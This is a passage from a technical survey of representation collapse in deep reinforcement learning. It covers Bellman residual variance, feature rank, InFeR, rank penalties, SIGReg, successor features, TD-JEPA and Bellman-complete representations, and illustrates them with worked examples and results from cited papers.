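In both rows the average error on the first step is zero, so the whole first-step loss is variance. Halving the gap between the values of the winning and losing states halves the total loss but makes two of the three values wrong.

Sampling two independent next states would again solve this. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the two errors, the average of $\delta_1\delta_2$ equals the squared average error, with no variance term. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits this remedy to Baird and notes that it is seldom available without a simulator that can return to an earlier state. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) describes the single-sample loss as a poor proxy for value error, which leads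 to slow learning and inaccurate solutions.

In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so a second sample is unnecessary. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that drawing two samples makes the updates noisier.

### Holding the target fixed

Temporal-difference learning treats $y = r + \gamma V(s')$ as a constant. The best $V(s)$ is then the average of $y$, however much $y$ varies, and the update does not pull the next values together. In the coin-toss example, the target for the winning state is its reward, so its value goes to 1. However, treating $y$ as a constant gives up the convergence guarantee. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* notes that most methods of this type can diverge with nonlinear networks or with data from another policy.

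One source of instability is that the same weights produce the estimate and the target. A step that raises $V(s)$ will often raise $V(s')$ as well, because neighbouring states have similar features, so the target moves away as the estimate approaches it. A target network reduces this problem because its weights change only every few thousand steps or as a slow moving average. Training becomes a series of regressions on targets that stay still for a while.

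When there is no reward, neither method adds information. For the two states that swap nine times in ten, with $\gamma = 0.9$, both methods erase the difference between the states' values long before they erase the shared level. With the values written as $V(A) = m + d$ and $V(B) = m - d$, $m$ is the shared level and $d$ is half the difference. If each value changes at a rate equal to its average error, temporal-difference learning shrinks $m$ at a rate of 0.1 and $d$ at a rate of 1.72, so after two units of time 82% of $m$ remains but only 3% of $d$. Gradient descent on half the squared residual shrinks $m$ at a rate of 0.01 and $d$ at a rate of 3.25, of which 0.29 comes from the variance term.

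A target network delays this decay. Without reward, each round of training fits the value network to $\gamma$ times the target network's value of the next state. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the target network is updated every 2,500 steps and the fit is perfect in each round, the shared level takes 69 updates, or about 172,000 steps, to halve. The difference between the two states' values halves within three updates.

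Once a reward signal exists, bootstrapping (building targets from the network's own estimates) can carry it backwards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* for a constructed family of environments with $H$ stages. Each stage has its own small network, which starts with an output of zero, and the target network is copied after every gradient step. If only the last stage gives a reward, its network starts learning at the first update, the network before it at the second, and so on back to the first stage. The later networks' estimates can be useful targets for the earlier networks even while they are still inaccurate.

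The proof requires the target to contain a signal of some minimum strength, and the agent explores by choosing actions uniformly at random. If the agent never receives a reward, every target is zero from the start and the networks never change.

### Features without a reward

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) analyses how temporal-difference learning changes values and features in environments of any size. When there is no reward, the component of the value function along an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays at the rate $1 - \gamma\lambda$. Components with the largest eigenvalues last longest, so the shrinking value function comes to reflect how the environment moves between states. Under Monte Carlo learning, which trains directly on the total reward of complete episodes, all components decay at the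 same rate, so the initial function keeps its shape as it shrinks.

A network learns its features and its output weights together, and the outcome depends on which vanishes first. Without reward, the equations for the feature matrix $\Phi$ (one row per state) and the weights are

$$\dot\Phi = -\alpha\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi w w^\top, \qquad \dot w = -\beta\,\Phi^\top (I - \gamma P)\,\Phi w ,$$

where $P$ is the transition matrix under the agent's policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. If $w$ reaches zero, the features stop changing. They have not collapsed, but they have not learned about the environment either.

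Lyle and Rowland then considered a network with many output heads, each predicting the same value with its own fixed random weights. As the number of heads grows, the features follow $\dot\Phi = -(I-\gamma P)\Phi$. The space they span approaches the span of the slowest-decaying eigenvectors, while the features shrink to zero. This result depends on keeping the heads fixed. When the heads were also trained in a small four-room grid world, one feature came to resemble a smooth eigenvector and later converged to a jagged one with the most negative eigenvalue.

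One remedy is to give each head its own random reward function, called a random cumulant, as a grounding signal and train the head to predict the resulting value. In the limit of many heads, the features converge to $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}Z$, where $Z$ is a random matrix, so they do not vanish.

They tested this on five Atari games and a version of Pong in which the agent never sees negative rewards, using Double DQN, a variant of DQN less prone to overestimating values. Random cumulants generally did well where rewards were sparse, particularly in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must complete a long sequence of moves before its first reward. They also helped in games with frequent rewards, which the theory had not predicted, although training on Seaquest was unstable. Removing rewards from three other games made them too hard for every agent, so the test covers only two sparse-reward games.

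### Feature rank and InFeR

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this collapse in full-sized agents. They measured *feature rank*. Stack the features of $n$ sampled states into a matrix, divide it by $\sqrt n$ and count the singular values above a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\rho = \Big|\Big\{\sigma \in \mathrm{SVD}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\phi(X)\Big) : \sigma > \varepsilon\Big\}\Big| .$$

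They used 5,000 states and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Unlike effective rank, feature rank falls when all the features shrink towards zero.

Double DQN, Double DQN with random cumulants, and QR-DQN each played Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, and Pong, which awards a point after every rally. QR-DQN uses many outputs to predict a distribution of future rewards. Feature rank was higher in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge it fell for several agents, most for QR-DQN. Adding random cumulants to Double DQN kept the rank higher there and also raised the score.

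Lyle and colleagues use the theory of networks with many output heads to explain why QR-DQN's features collapse. Each head has to fit a target of zero, and together the heads push every dimension of the features towards zero. ReLU units make recovery harder because a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and then passes back no gradient, so a unit whose output drifts towards zero can get stuck there.

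The most direct evidence that collapse blocks learning is one unlucky run on Pong without negative rewards. A beginner loses nearly every point, so without the penalty almost all rewards are zero. In this run, the features collapsed early, and the agent began to win only after its feature rank recovered. This order fits the claim that an agent needs sufficient rank to learn. But a few lucky points could have both restored the rank and improved the play, and one run is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

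Among the games where Rainbow stayed below human level, it scored under half the human average when its features had low rank, and tended to score better when they had high rank. Lyle and colleagues conclude that an agent needs sufficient rank to make progress, but can still fail for other reasons, such as poor exploration.

Their remedy, *Initial Feature Regularization* (InFeR), adds $k$ linear heads $g_i$ to the features and trains them to keep reproducing what they produced before training, scaled up by a constant $\beta$:

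$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_i(x;\theta) - \beta\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2 .$$

$\theta$ denotes the current weights and $\theta_0$ the initial ones. The targets come from a frozen random network, as in the experiment that led to BYOL. The frozen network's outputs already differ between screens, so the heads can match them only if the features stay distinct.

With ten heads and $\beta = 100$, InFeR improved Rainbow's overall performance on the 57 Atari games. The gains came mainly in games where Rainbow had scored far below human level, including Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN normally scores nothing in that game because it explores only by occasionally pressing a random button. Double DQN with InFeR overtook plain Rainbow there in the last 40 million of 200 million frames. InFeR contains no information about the reward, so the agent must still have reached a reward by chance. A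 network with intact features could presumably learn more from that reward.

InFeR slowed learning in some games where collapse was not the obstacle, including Asteroids, where rewards are frequent. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this slowdown and in some games eliminated or reversed it. Tying features to their initial outputs leaves the network less capacity to fit new values, and a wider layer adds capacity. Appending the features of a frozen random network to Rainbow's own features did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the whole network learns rather than by supplying useful random features.

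### The dispute over rank and performance

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), before the work on InFeR, that value networks lose rank even in games with frequent rewards. They measured rank with *srank*, the smallest number of singular values that together make up 99% of the total. Many papers call this effective rank, but it differs from the entropy-based measure of that name. Suppose a network has two features with the following singular values after division by $\sqrt n$.

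| Singular values | Effective rank | srank | Feature rank ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 and 0.05 | 1.03 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A network can therefore collapse by one measure and look healthy by another.

Kumar and colleagues studied offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded play. After an initial period, srank fell on Atari games, simulated robots and a small grid world. On Atari, only 20 to 100 of 512 dimensions remained in use, and scores generally deteriorated along with the rank. Training on four times as much data did not prevent the decline. Agents that collected their own data showed the same pattern when they made more gradient updates per step in the environment.

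"Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning" traced the loss of feature rank to bootstrapping, in which a value network is trained on targets computed from its own predictions. Reinitialising the network at the start of every round did not prevent the loss of rank, and neither did evaluating one fixed policy. Replacing the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns prevented it.

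Their theory starts from a case without reward in which each state leads back to itself. The target is then nearly a copy of the previous estimate, and reusing the old weights would fit it without raising the rank. But gradient descent in multi-layer networks favours low-rank solutions, so it settles on one with a small error and a lower rank, and the next round starts from there. Bootstrapping repeats this many times. The same happens when values are close to correct, because the targets again hardly differ from the previous estimates. The analysis models gradient descent's bias as an explicit penalty on rank, which is a simplification.

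As a remedy, they penalised the gap between the largest and smallest singular values of the features:

$$L_p = \sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2 .$$

On a dataset of 5% of the recorded Atari play, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an agent designed for offline data, in 11 of the 16, by a median of 14.1%. When agents collected their own data, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues think the penalty treats a symptom. It also cannot prevent collapse in an agent that never sees a reward, because multiplying all features by $c$ multiplies the penalty by $c^2$, and setting them to zero makes it zero.

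Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, questioned the link between srank and performance. When they varied only the learning rate of one algorithm, a higher rank went with a higher score. When they also varied the architecture, losses and other settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with a collapsed rank played as well as the best, and some with a high rank played poorly.

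This is partly because rank changes for different reasons during training. In DQN with ReLU units, srank first falls harmlessly within a handful of updates, often to a single digit, while the network learns simple behaviour. It then rises as play improves. In long runs it can fall again, often to 1, and the score tends to fall with it as many ReLU units stop responding to any input. Gulcehre and colleagues saw this late collapse only in offline temporal-difference learning, but their results suggest that bootstrapping alone does not explain it. A low rank at the end of training can therefore mean that the network has barely begun to learn or that it has gone through this late collapse.

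Replacing ReLU with tanh, which does not cut off negative inputs, raised the final srank by 67, and cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered it by 54. Updating the target network every 200 steps instead of every 2,500 lowered it by about 15 (± 8). With tanh, srank mostly had no significant effect on the score.

Gulcehre and colleagues also compared Asterix, an easy game with frequent rewards, with Gravitar, where rewards are sparse. In Gravitar, ReLU networks with ranks above the lowest quarter had normalised scores 1.65 higher than the rest. In Asterix, the difference was 0.08. This fits Lyle and colleagues' finding that rank matters most where rewards are rare. But Gulcehre and colleagues warn that rank may not cause such differences, since other properties of the network can affect both rank and score.

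Results on the amount of data were mixed. In training curves for individual games, agents trained on 5% of the recorded data collapsed in both rank and score, and more data made the collapse less severe. But across the wide range of settings on Asterix and Gravitar, cutting the data to 5% had no detectable effect on the final srank, which changed by 5 ± 8. The kind of data also mattered. In Ice Hockey, where the recorded player performed poorly and most of the data were random play, DQN's rank stayed low throughout and the agent never learned complex behaviour.

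### A Gaussian regulariser for the features

Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* that an agent's features should follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction. They enforce this with SIGReg, which compares random one-dimensional projections of the features with a bell curve.

The argument concerns how well the last layer can follow a moving target. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$, which they assume stays constant, $b$ the average of the features times the target, and $e$ the gap between the current weights and the best ones. Under gradient descent in infinitely small steps,

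$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|^2 = -4\,e^\top\Sigma\,e - 2\,e^\top\Sigma^{-1}\dot b .$$

The first term reduces the gap, and the second comes from the target's movement. A steadily moving target leaves a lag of $\dot b/(2s^2)$ along a direction in which the features have variance $s$. If two directions share a total variance of 2 equally, the lag is $0.5\,\dot b$ in each. If the split is 1.9 and 0.1, the lag along the low-variance direction is $50\,\dot b$. Spreading the variance evenly avoids such low-variance directions. The bell shape is meant to limit rare, extreme feature values that could disturb the weights.

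The main agent was PQN, a Q-learning method that collects experience from many copies of the environment at once. SIGReg improved performance on about 90% of ten representative Atari games and had the largest average gain of the regularisers tested. VICReg, which does not require a bell-shaped distribution, helped less, as did two versions of SIGReg that aimed for distributions with more extreme values. The results suggest that the shape of the distribution matters as well as its spread. In a simpler test, where a linear model tracked a target that changed from time to time, features with heavier tails caused temporary jumps in error even when their variance was equal in all directions.

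SIGReg improved PQN in 51 of the 57 Atari games, measured by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns quickly and reaches a high final score. The median improvement was 138% and the mean was 889%, but the median is the better summary because a few games in which PQN scored close to zero can produce very large percentages. With SIGReg, rank stayed high and fewer units became inactive. SIGReg also improved PPO in most games, but by less. PPO trains a policy directly and relies less on bootstrapped values.

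SIGReg does not depend on which differences between states matter. If every reward is zero, the last layer's weights can still all go to zero, and the encoder can satisfy the regulariser by spreading the features along any variation in the input, useful or not. Saheb Pasand and colleagues acknowledge that equal spread may be a poor choice for tasks that need highly structured features.

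## Successor features: a Bellman loss whose targets are learned

Value learning avoids the constant solution because training cannot change the reward. Some agents replace the reward in the Bellman equation with a vector that the network itself produces, which makes the constant solution possible again.

### Predicting the features an agent will meet

Suppose a network describes each state by a vector $\phi(s)$, its *base features*, and the reward for entering a state $s'$ is the weighted sum $\phi(s')^\top w$. The *successor features* of a state and action are the discounted sum of the base features that the agent can expect to meet afterwards under its policy:

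$$\psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\phi(s_3) + \dots\big],$$

where $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the states that follow. Action values then take only a dot product, $Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w$. The idea goes back to Dayan's *successor representation* of 1993, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes as the discounted number of future visits to each state. It is the special case with one base feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

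In the two-state environment, where the state swaps nine times in ten, let $\phi(A) = (1, 1)$ and $\phi(B) = (1, -1)$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first feature never changes, so its discounted sum is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The second is multiplied by −0.8 on average at each step, so its discounted sum from A is $-0.8/(1+0.72) \approx -0.47$. Hence $\psi(A) = (10, -0.47)$ and $\psi(B) = (10, 0.47)$.

A reward of 1 for entering A corresponds to $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, which gives A a value of 4.77 and B a value of 5.23. B has the higher value because the agent usually moves from B to A. If the reward moves to B, $w$ becomes $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the two values swap, while $\psi$ stays the same. An agent with good successor features can therefore adapt to a new reward by relearning only $w$, as long as its policy doesn't change.

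### A zero loss at any constant

Successor features obey a Bellman equation, so the standard way to learn them is to reduce its residual:

$$L = \tfrac12\,\big\|\phi(s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',a') - \psi(s,a)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action. If the base features are given in advance, this is ordinary value learning done once per feature, with $\phi(s')$ in the role of the reward. A constant $\psi$ then fails, because the features differ between states.

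If the network learns $\phi$ as well, it can make the "reward" constant too. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, set $\phi = c_1$ and $\psi = c_2$ for every state and action. The expression inside the norm becomes $c_1 + \gamma c_2 - c_2$, which is zero whenever

$$c_1 = (1-\gamma)\,c_2 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the constants $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 10$ satisfy $c_2 = c_1 + \gamma c_2$. These are the values of the first feature in the two-state example, so the collapsed solution consists of correct successor features for a useless base feature. In ordinary value learning, a constant value $v$ satisfies the Bellman equation only if the environment's reward is $(1-\gamma)v$ at every step. Here the base feature takes the place of the reward, and the encoder can learn to make it constant.

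As with latent prediction, neither more data nor a stop-gradient on the target removes this solution. Chua and colleagues scale $\phi$ to length 1, which rules out $\phi = 0$ but still allows every state to share one unit vector. At their discount of 0.99, $\psi$ is then 100 times that vector.

An agent trained with this loss on images of a small two-room grid performed poorly, and the average cosine similarity between pairs of its successor features rose towards 1. The features also formed poorly separated clusters. Their silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next, was low. Their Davies–Bouldin score, which rises when clusters are wide and close together, was high.

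The cosine result is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks, because summing over a long future makes successor features alike even when nothing has collapsed. The constant part of the base features accumulates and the rest cancels. In the two-state example, the base features are perpendicular, but the correct successor features, $(10, -0.47)$ and $(10, 0.47)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.996. The cluster scores and the poor returns are stronger evidence of collapse.

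### Replacing the loss

Chua and colleagues drop the standard loss and train on the two equations that define what successor features are for, one for rewards and one for values:

$$L_w = \tfrac12\big(r - \mathrm{sg}(\phi(s'))^\top w\big)^2, \qquad L_\psi = \tfrac12\big(\hat y - \psi(s,a,w)^\top w\big)^2 ,$$

$$\hat y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \psi(s',a',w)^\top w .$$

A target network computes the $\psi$ in $\hat y$. $L_w$ trains only $w$, while $L_\psi$ trains $\psi$ and the encoder, whose normalised output is $\phi$. The network also takes $w$ as an input, so its successor features can depend on the task. Apart from this extra input, $L_\psi$ is a Q-learning loss for a network whose last-layer weights come from reward prediction.

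Their argument against collapse is that constants do not minimise these losses, because $r$ and $\hat y$ vary between states. This depends entirely on the reward, since $\hat y$ varies only when $r$ does if $\psi$ is constant. The argument holds when rewards are frequent and varied. If one step in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, a constant representation has a mean squared error of only about 0.001 in either equation (leaving aside the ends of episodes). If the data contain no reward, $w = 0$ makes both losses zero for every encoder, including a constant one, just as $V = 0$ does in value learning without reward.

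The method has some protection in that case. The gradient of $L_\psi$ with respect to $\psi$ is proportional to $w$, so once $w$ reaches zero the encoder stops changing and keeps whatever distinctions it has. Because $\phi$ has length 1, the first rewarded step moves $w$ away from zero again. The stop-gradient has an unusual role here because it keeps a grounded loss from training the features. Chua and colleagues cite earlier work by Ma and colleagues in which reward prediction under sparse rewards drove the base features towards zero. Their agent learned worse in a 3D maze when they removed the stop-gradient.

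Chua and colleagues also offer a proof that minimising the new losses minimises the standard one, but it establishes only that the new gradient is the old one projected onto $w$. Errors perpendicular to $w$ have no effect on $L_\psi$. In the two-state example with the reward at A, $\psi(A) = (9.53, 0)$ and $\psi(B) = (10.47, 0)$ give the right values, 4.77 and 5.23. These vectors are parallel, so their cosine similarity is 1, and they still give the old values when the reward moves to B. The new losses therefore permit dimensional collapse of $\psi$, and an agent whose $\psi$ collapsed this way would have to relearn it from rewards after every change of task.

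The experiments suggest that this does not happen completely. In a grid divided by a wall, Chua and colleagues compared the learned successor features with the exact successor representation. The rank correlation rose during training from 0.24 to 0.32 when the agent saw only its surroundings, and from 0.11 to 0.33 when it saw the whole grid. The features had picked up some, but far from all, of the environment's dynamics.

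The agents' returns were better than that modest correlation might suggest. Agents learned from images and faced two tasks in sequence, with changes in the goal, the layout or both, and in most settings they went through the sequence twice. In the 10-by-10 grids, which give a reward only at the goal, the new method matched or beat Double DQN and the other successor-feature agents, and it transferred better to later tasks. It also learned well in a 3D maze of four rooms. On a single task in the grids and the maze, it only equalled Double DQN. In MuJoCo, agents first learned to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, then to make it run backwards or faster, or to control a different robot, and the new method beat every baseline tested there. Rewards in these environments are sparse, but ordinary random exploration reaches them, so the experiments do not test the case in which the argument against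 collapse fails.

The same pair of losses also works when the environment keeps changing. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) let the slipperiness of a maze and the mass of simulated robots drift during training. Resetting parts of the network, a common remedy for networks that stop learning, did worse than tying its weights to a chain of progressively slower copies. The copies worked better on successor features than on Q-values. They resemble an EMA target, but they act directly on the trained network's weights instead of supplying its targets.

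### Reconstruction, orthogonality, pretraining and fixed features

Chua and colleagues credit Machado and colleagues (2020) with pointing out the constant solution earlier. To avoid it, Machado and colleagues also trained the network to predict the next image from the base features and the action. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* describes an older method, by Kulkarni and colleagues (2016), that reconstructs the current state and predicts the reward from the base features. That method's separate loss for $\psi$ does not train the base features.

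A constant representation cannot reconstruct varied images, but its reconstruction loss depends on how much the pixels differ from one image to another. In a 10-by-10 grid seen from above, a decoder that always draws the empty grid is wrong in about one cell out of a hundred, the one containing the agent. The reconstruction loss therefore only weakly trains the encoder to represent the agent, which is what matters in the image.

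An orthogonality penalty works on the representations directly. The version that Chua and colleagues tested is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(u)^\top\phi(v))^2 - \|\phi(u)\|^2 - \|\phi(v)\|^2\big],$$

where $s'$ follows $s$, and $u$ and $v$ are two states drawn at random. The part multiplied by $\lambda$ spreads the features, while the first term pulls successive states together. In the two-state environment the pull can win. With $\lambda = 1$, the value they used, identical unit vectors for A and B give a loss of −1, and perpendicular ones give 0.3. Only a $\lambda$ above 1.8 makes it worthwhile to tell the states apart. The problem is milder in mazes, where one step changes little, so neighbouring states can reasonably have similar features.

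In pretraining, by contrast, the agent first explores without a reward and learns features that spread its experience widely, then learns the task. The method tested here, APS (Liu and Abbeel, 2021), was designed for these two separate phases, and a change in the environment can make the first phase obsolete. Another option is to leave the base features at their random starting values, which makes the constant solution unreachable.

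The table gives the correlation with the exact successor representation after training, in the grid divided by a wall.

| Agent | Sees its surroundings | Sees the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| new losses | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| new losses and reconstruction | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| new losses and orthogonality | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| new losses and the standard loss | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| random fixed base features | 0.29 | 0.06 |
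| pretraining (APS) | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Reconstruction fails in the whole-grid view, as expected from the pixel count. The orthogonality penalty did as well on this measure as the new losses alone, but agents trained with it were often slower to find a good policy. In one fully visible grid, where training kept old experience across tasks, these agents did slightly better in the end.

The agents with reconstruction and orthogonality terms also trained on $L_w$ and $L_\psi$, so this comparison shows only that the extra terms add little to a loss already grounded in the reward. It does not show how well they would prevent collapse under the standard loss in data with no reward, which is where an agent would need them.

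Some fixed base features make it unnecessary to learn $\psi$. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses eigenvectors of the transition matrix. The successor feature of an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the eigenvector multiplied by $\lambda/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which gives the 10 and the −0.47 in the two-state example. Only $w$ is then left to learn, by linear regression on the immediate rewards, but the eigenvectors must first be known or estimated. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also uses given base features and reports no collapse for that reason, but it names collapse as a risk for any extension that learns them.

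### TD-JEPA: successor features without a reward

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) returns to the standard loss and learns everything in it from recorded transitions without rewards. The aim is *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, in which a trained agent receives a new reward function and acts on it without further training. The reward can no longer prevent collapse, so preventing it depends on how training proceeds.

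The system has two encoders. A state encoder $f$ prepares the input for prediction and control, and a task encoder $\phi$ supplies the base features. A robot in a building may need its joint angles for control and the floor plan for its tasks, which is the reason for keeping them apart. A predictor $T$ estimates the successor features of $\phi$ for a whole family of policies, indexed by a vector $z$:

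$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(f(s),a,z) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\phi(s')\big) - \gamma\,\mathrm{sg}\big(T(f(s'),a',z)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

This loss trains $f$ and $T$. A second loss, with the roles of $f$ and $\phi$ swapped and its own predictor, trains $\phi$ to predict the successor features of $f$. Each policy chooses the action that maximises $T(f(s),a,z)^\top z$. Given a reward function, linear regression of sampled rewards on $\phi$ gives the vector $z$, and the policy for that $z$ can be used without further training. Rare rewards can make the regression inaccurate, but they don't affect the representation, which is trained without rewards.

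Bagatella and colleagues compare TD-JEPA with BYOL-γ, from *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025). BYOL-γ predicts the representation of a state drawn from the discounted future, so its predictor also approximates successor features, up to the factor $1-\gamma$. It needs recorded trajectories and learns about the policy that produced them, whereas TD-JEPA can learn about its own policies from single transitions. The drawback of TD-JEPA is that its target contains the predictor itself.

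The constants $\phi = c_1$ and $T = c_2$ still minimise the TD-JEPA loss. The guarantee that training will not reach them extends the covariance theorem for agents that predict one step ahead. It assumes finitely many states, linear predictors without action inputs, infinitely small encoder steps, and predictors that are optimal at every moment. Under these assumptions, the one-step argument applies to every policy's predictor at once, so each encoder's covariance matrix never changes.

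The outcome therefore depends on how the encoders are initialised. Encoders that start with an identity covariance matrix, for example, keep it, while collapsed encoders stay collapsed. The predictors' initialisation doesn't matter, because the theorem assumes they are optimal at every moment.

That last assumption can fail when the data are narrow. The target contains the predictor, so the best predictor must agree with a target computed from itself. Suppose a single feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, both states lead to state 2, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If exactly one third of the data start in state 1, no such predictor exists in general. If the share is larger, temporal-difference learning moves the predictor away from the solution. Data from the policy would soon consist almost entirely of state 2, which avoids the problem, but recorded data can have any mixture of the two states.

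Describing what the encoders learn requires stronger conditions, namely an identity covariance, equally frequent states and symmetric transition matrices. Under these conditions, the updates follow the gradients of losses that fit a low-rank approximation to the discounted state visits of all the policies. The error of that approximation bounds the error in the values for any reward function of limited size. Bagatella and colleagues can drop these conditions in theory by modifying the loss, but the new loss requires sampling transitions backwards in time, which is hard for a policy that did not produce the data.

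In practice the networks are nonlinear and the predictors imperfect, and the team does not rely on the theorem alone. It uses EMA targets and adds a penalty to each encoder,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\big(\phi_i^\top\phi_j\big)^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_i\|^2 ,$$

over the states $i$ and $j$ of a batch. The penalty has no term that pulls successive states together. In the two-state environment it is −0.5 for identical unit vectors and −0.75 for perpendicular ones, so it favours telling the states apart. Bagatella and colleagues report that this kind of regularisation is crucial for avoiding collapse, and the weights they tried for it ran from 0.01 to 10, never zero. Their results are thus evidence for latent prediction with a spread penalty, and say little about whether the training dynamics would suffice without one.

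The experiments covered 65 tasks of movement, navigation and manipulation. The data for the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) cover the environments broadly, while most of the data for OGBench come from expert-like behaviour and contain few alternative actions. DMC scores are out of 1,000, and OGBench scores are success rates in per cent.

| Method | DMC, images | DMC, sensors | OGBench, images | OGBench, sensors |
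|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 293 | 591 | 30.6 | 14.8 |
| forward-backward | 456 | 648 | 39.9 | 39.0 |
| BYOL, one step | 514 | 619 | 40.3 | 26.4 |
| BYOL-γ | 582 | 645 | 41.6 | 30.4 |
| TD-JEPA, one encoder | 598 | 658 | 39.7 | 35.2 |
| TD-JEPA | 629 | 661 | 41.3 | 38.0 |

The Laplacian method only pulls successive states together, so nothing but the penalty keeps it from collapsing. It has the lowest average of these methods in every column. The forward-backward method compares pairs of states. TD-JEPA's lead is clear only with images and broad data. On narrow data, where TD-JEPA added a term that keeps the policies close to the recorded actions, other methods equalled it. The learned features carry information about the environment. In an image-based maze, their similarity to a goal's features reflected the length of the shortest path to it, and frozen encoders were often good enough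 for later training on a task.

### Bellman-complete representations

A collapsed representation also hurts agents that only have to evaluate a policy. In *offline policy evaluation*, the learner uses data recorded by one policy to estimate how well another would do. *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier proofs that this can require exponentially many samples in some environments, even when the representation $\phi(s,a)$ can express the true values as $w^\top\phi$ and the data cover all its directions.

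They therefore ask for *linear Bellman completeness*: if the learner takes any linear function of $\phi$ as its value estimate, the reward plus the discounted next value is again a linear function of $\phi$. Each round of value learning then has an exact answer to find. Adding features does not necessarily help, because each new feature brings a next value of its own that the others must express. When no feature is redundant, the condition comes down to the existence of a matrix $M$ and a vector $\rho$, suitably bounded in size, such that

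$$M\phi(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s',a')\big], \qquad \rho^\top\phi(s,a) = r(s,a).$$

The left-hand equation is latent prediction. The zero representation satisfies it, and so does any constant representation with $M = \gamma I$. The reward equation excludes the zero representation unless every reward is zero. It does so only weakly under sparse reward, because the zero representation's squared error is the average squared reward, which is small when most rewards are zero.

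Chang and colleagues add a *coverage condition* that does not depend on the reward. The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$, with the expectation taken over the data, must stay above a fixed positive number. This rules out complete collapse, because every eigenvalue is 0 for a zero representation and at most one is above 0 for a constant representation with two or more dimensions. It also rules out dimensional collapse, because the smallest eigenvalue is 0 when a representation leaves a dimension unused.

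Their loss also removes the other reason to shrink, the variance from sampling a single next state ($0.36a^2$ in the two-state example, before discounting). They fit a second, flexible function $g$ to the same target and subtract its remaining error from the original loss. If $g$ can express the average next representation, that error is exactly the variance, so the difference estimates the ideal loss without a second sample. The two-state loss is then zero at every $a$, so shrinking the representation doesn't lower it.

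The practical version omits $g$ and replaces the eigenvalue constraint with a term that maximises $\log\det\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$, the sum of the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues. This sum goes to minus infinity as any eigenvalue approaches zero. Some of the experiments also use an EMA target.

The tests covered four image-based control tasks, with 100,000 recorded steps from a policy about a quarter as good as the one being evaluated. A linear value estimate was more accurate on these features than on features from SPR or from CURL, a contrastive method. On some tasks the errors with SPR and CURL grew exponentially with each evaluation round, even when half the data came from the policy being evaluated, so poor data coverage was not the only cause. But SPR ran here without its Q-learning head, and Schwarzer and colleagues had credited the Q-learning gradient with protecting it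 from collapse.

On a cheetah-running task, removing the log-determinant term left some directions of the representation with much less variance than others and made the value estimates worse. On a task of turning an object with a finger, training on that term alone, without the completeness loss, also made the estimates worse. Well-spread features do not make value learning stable if they cannot express the next values.

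The coverage condition concerns the representation on the recorded data, so an encoder can partly meet it by magnifying small differences between recorded states, but it cannot add states that the data lack. Chang and colleagues' error bound includes a term that multiplies any remaining failure of completeness by the gap between the recorded states and those the evaluated policy would visit. This term disappears only if completeness is exact.

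## Bisimulation metrics: distances built from rewards

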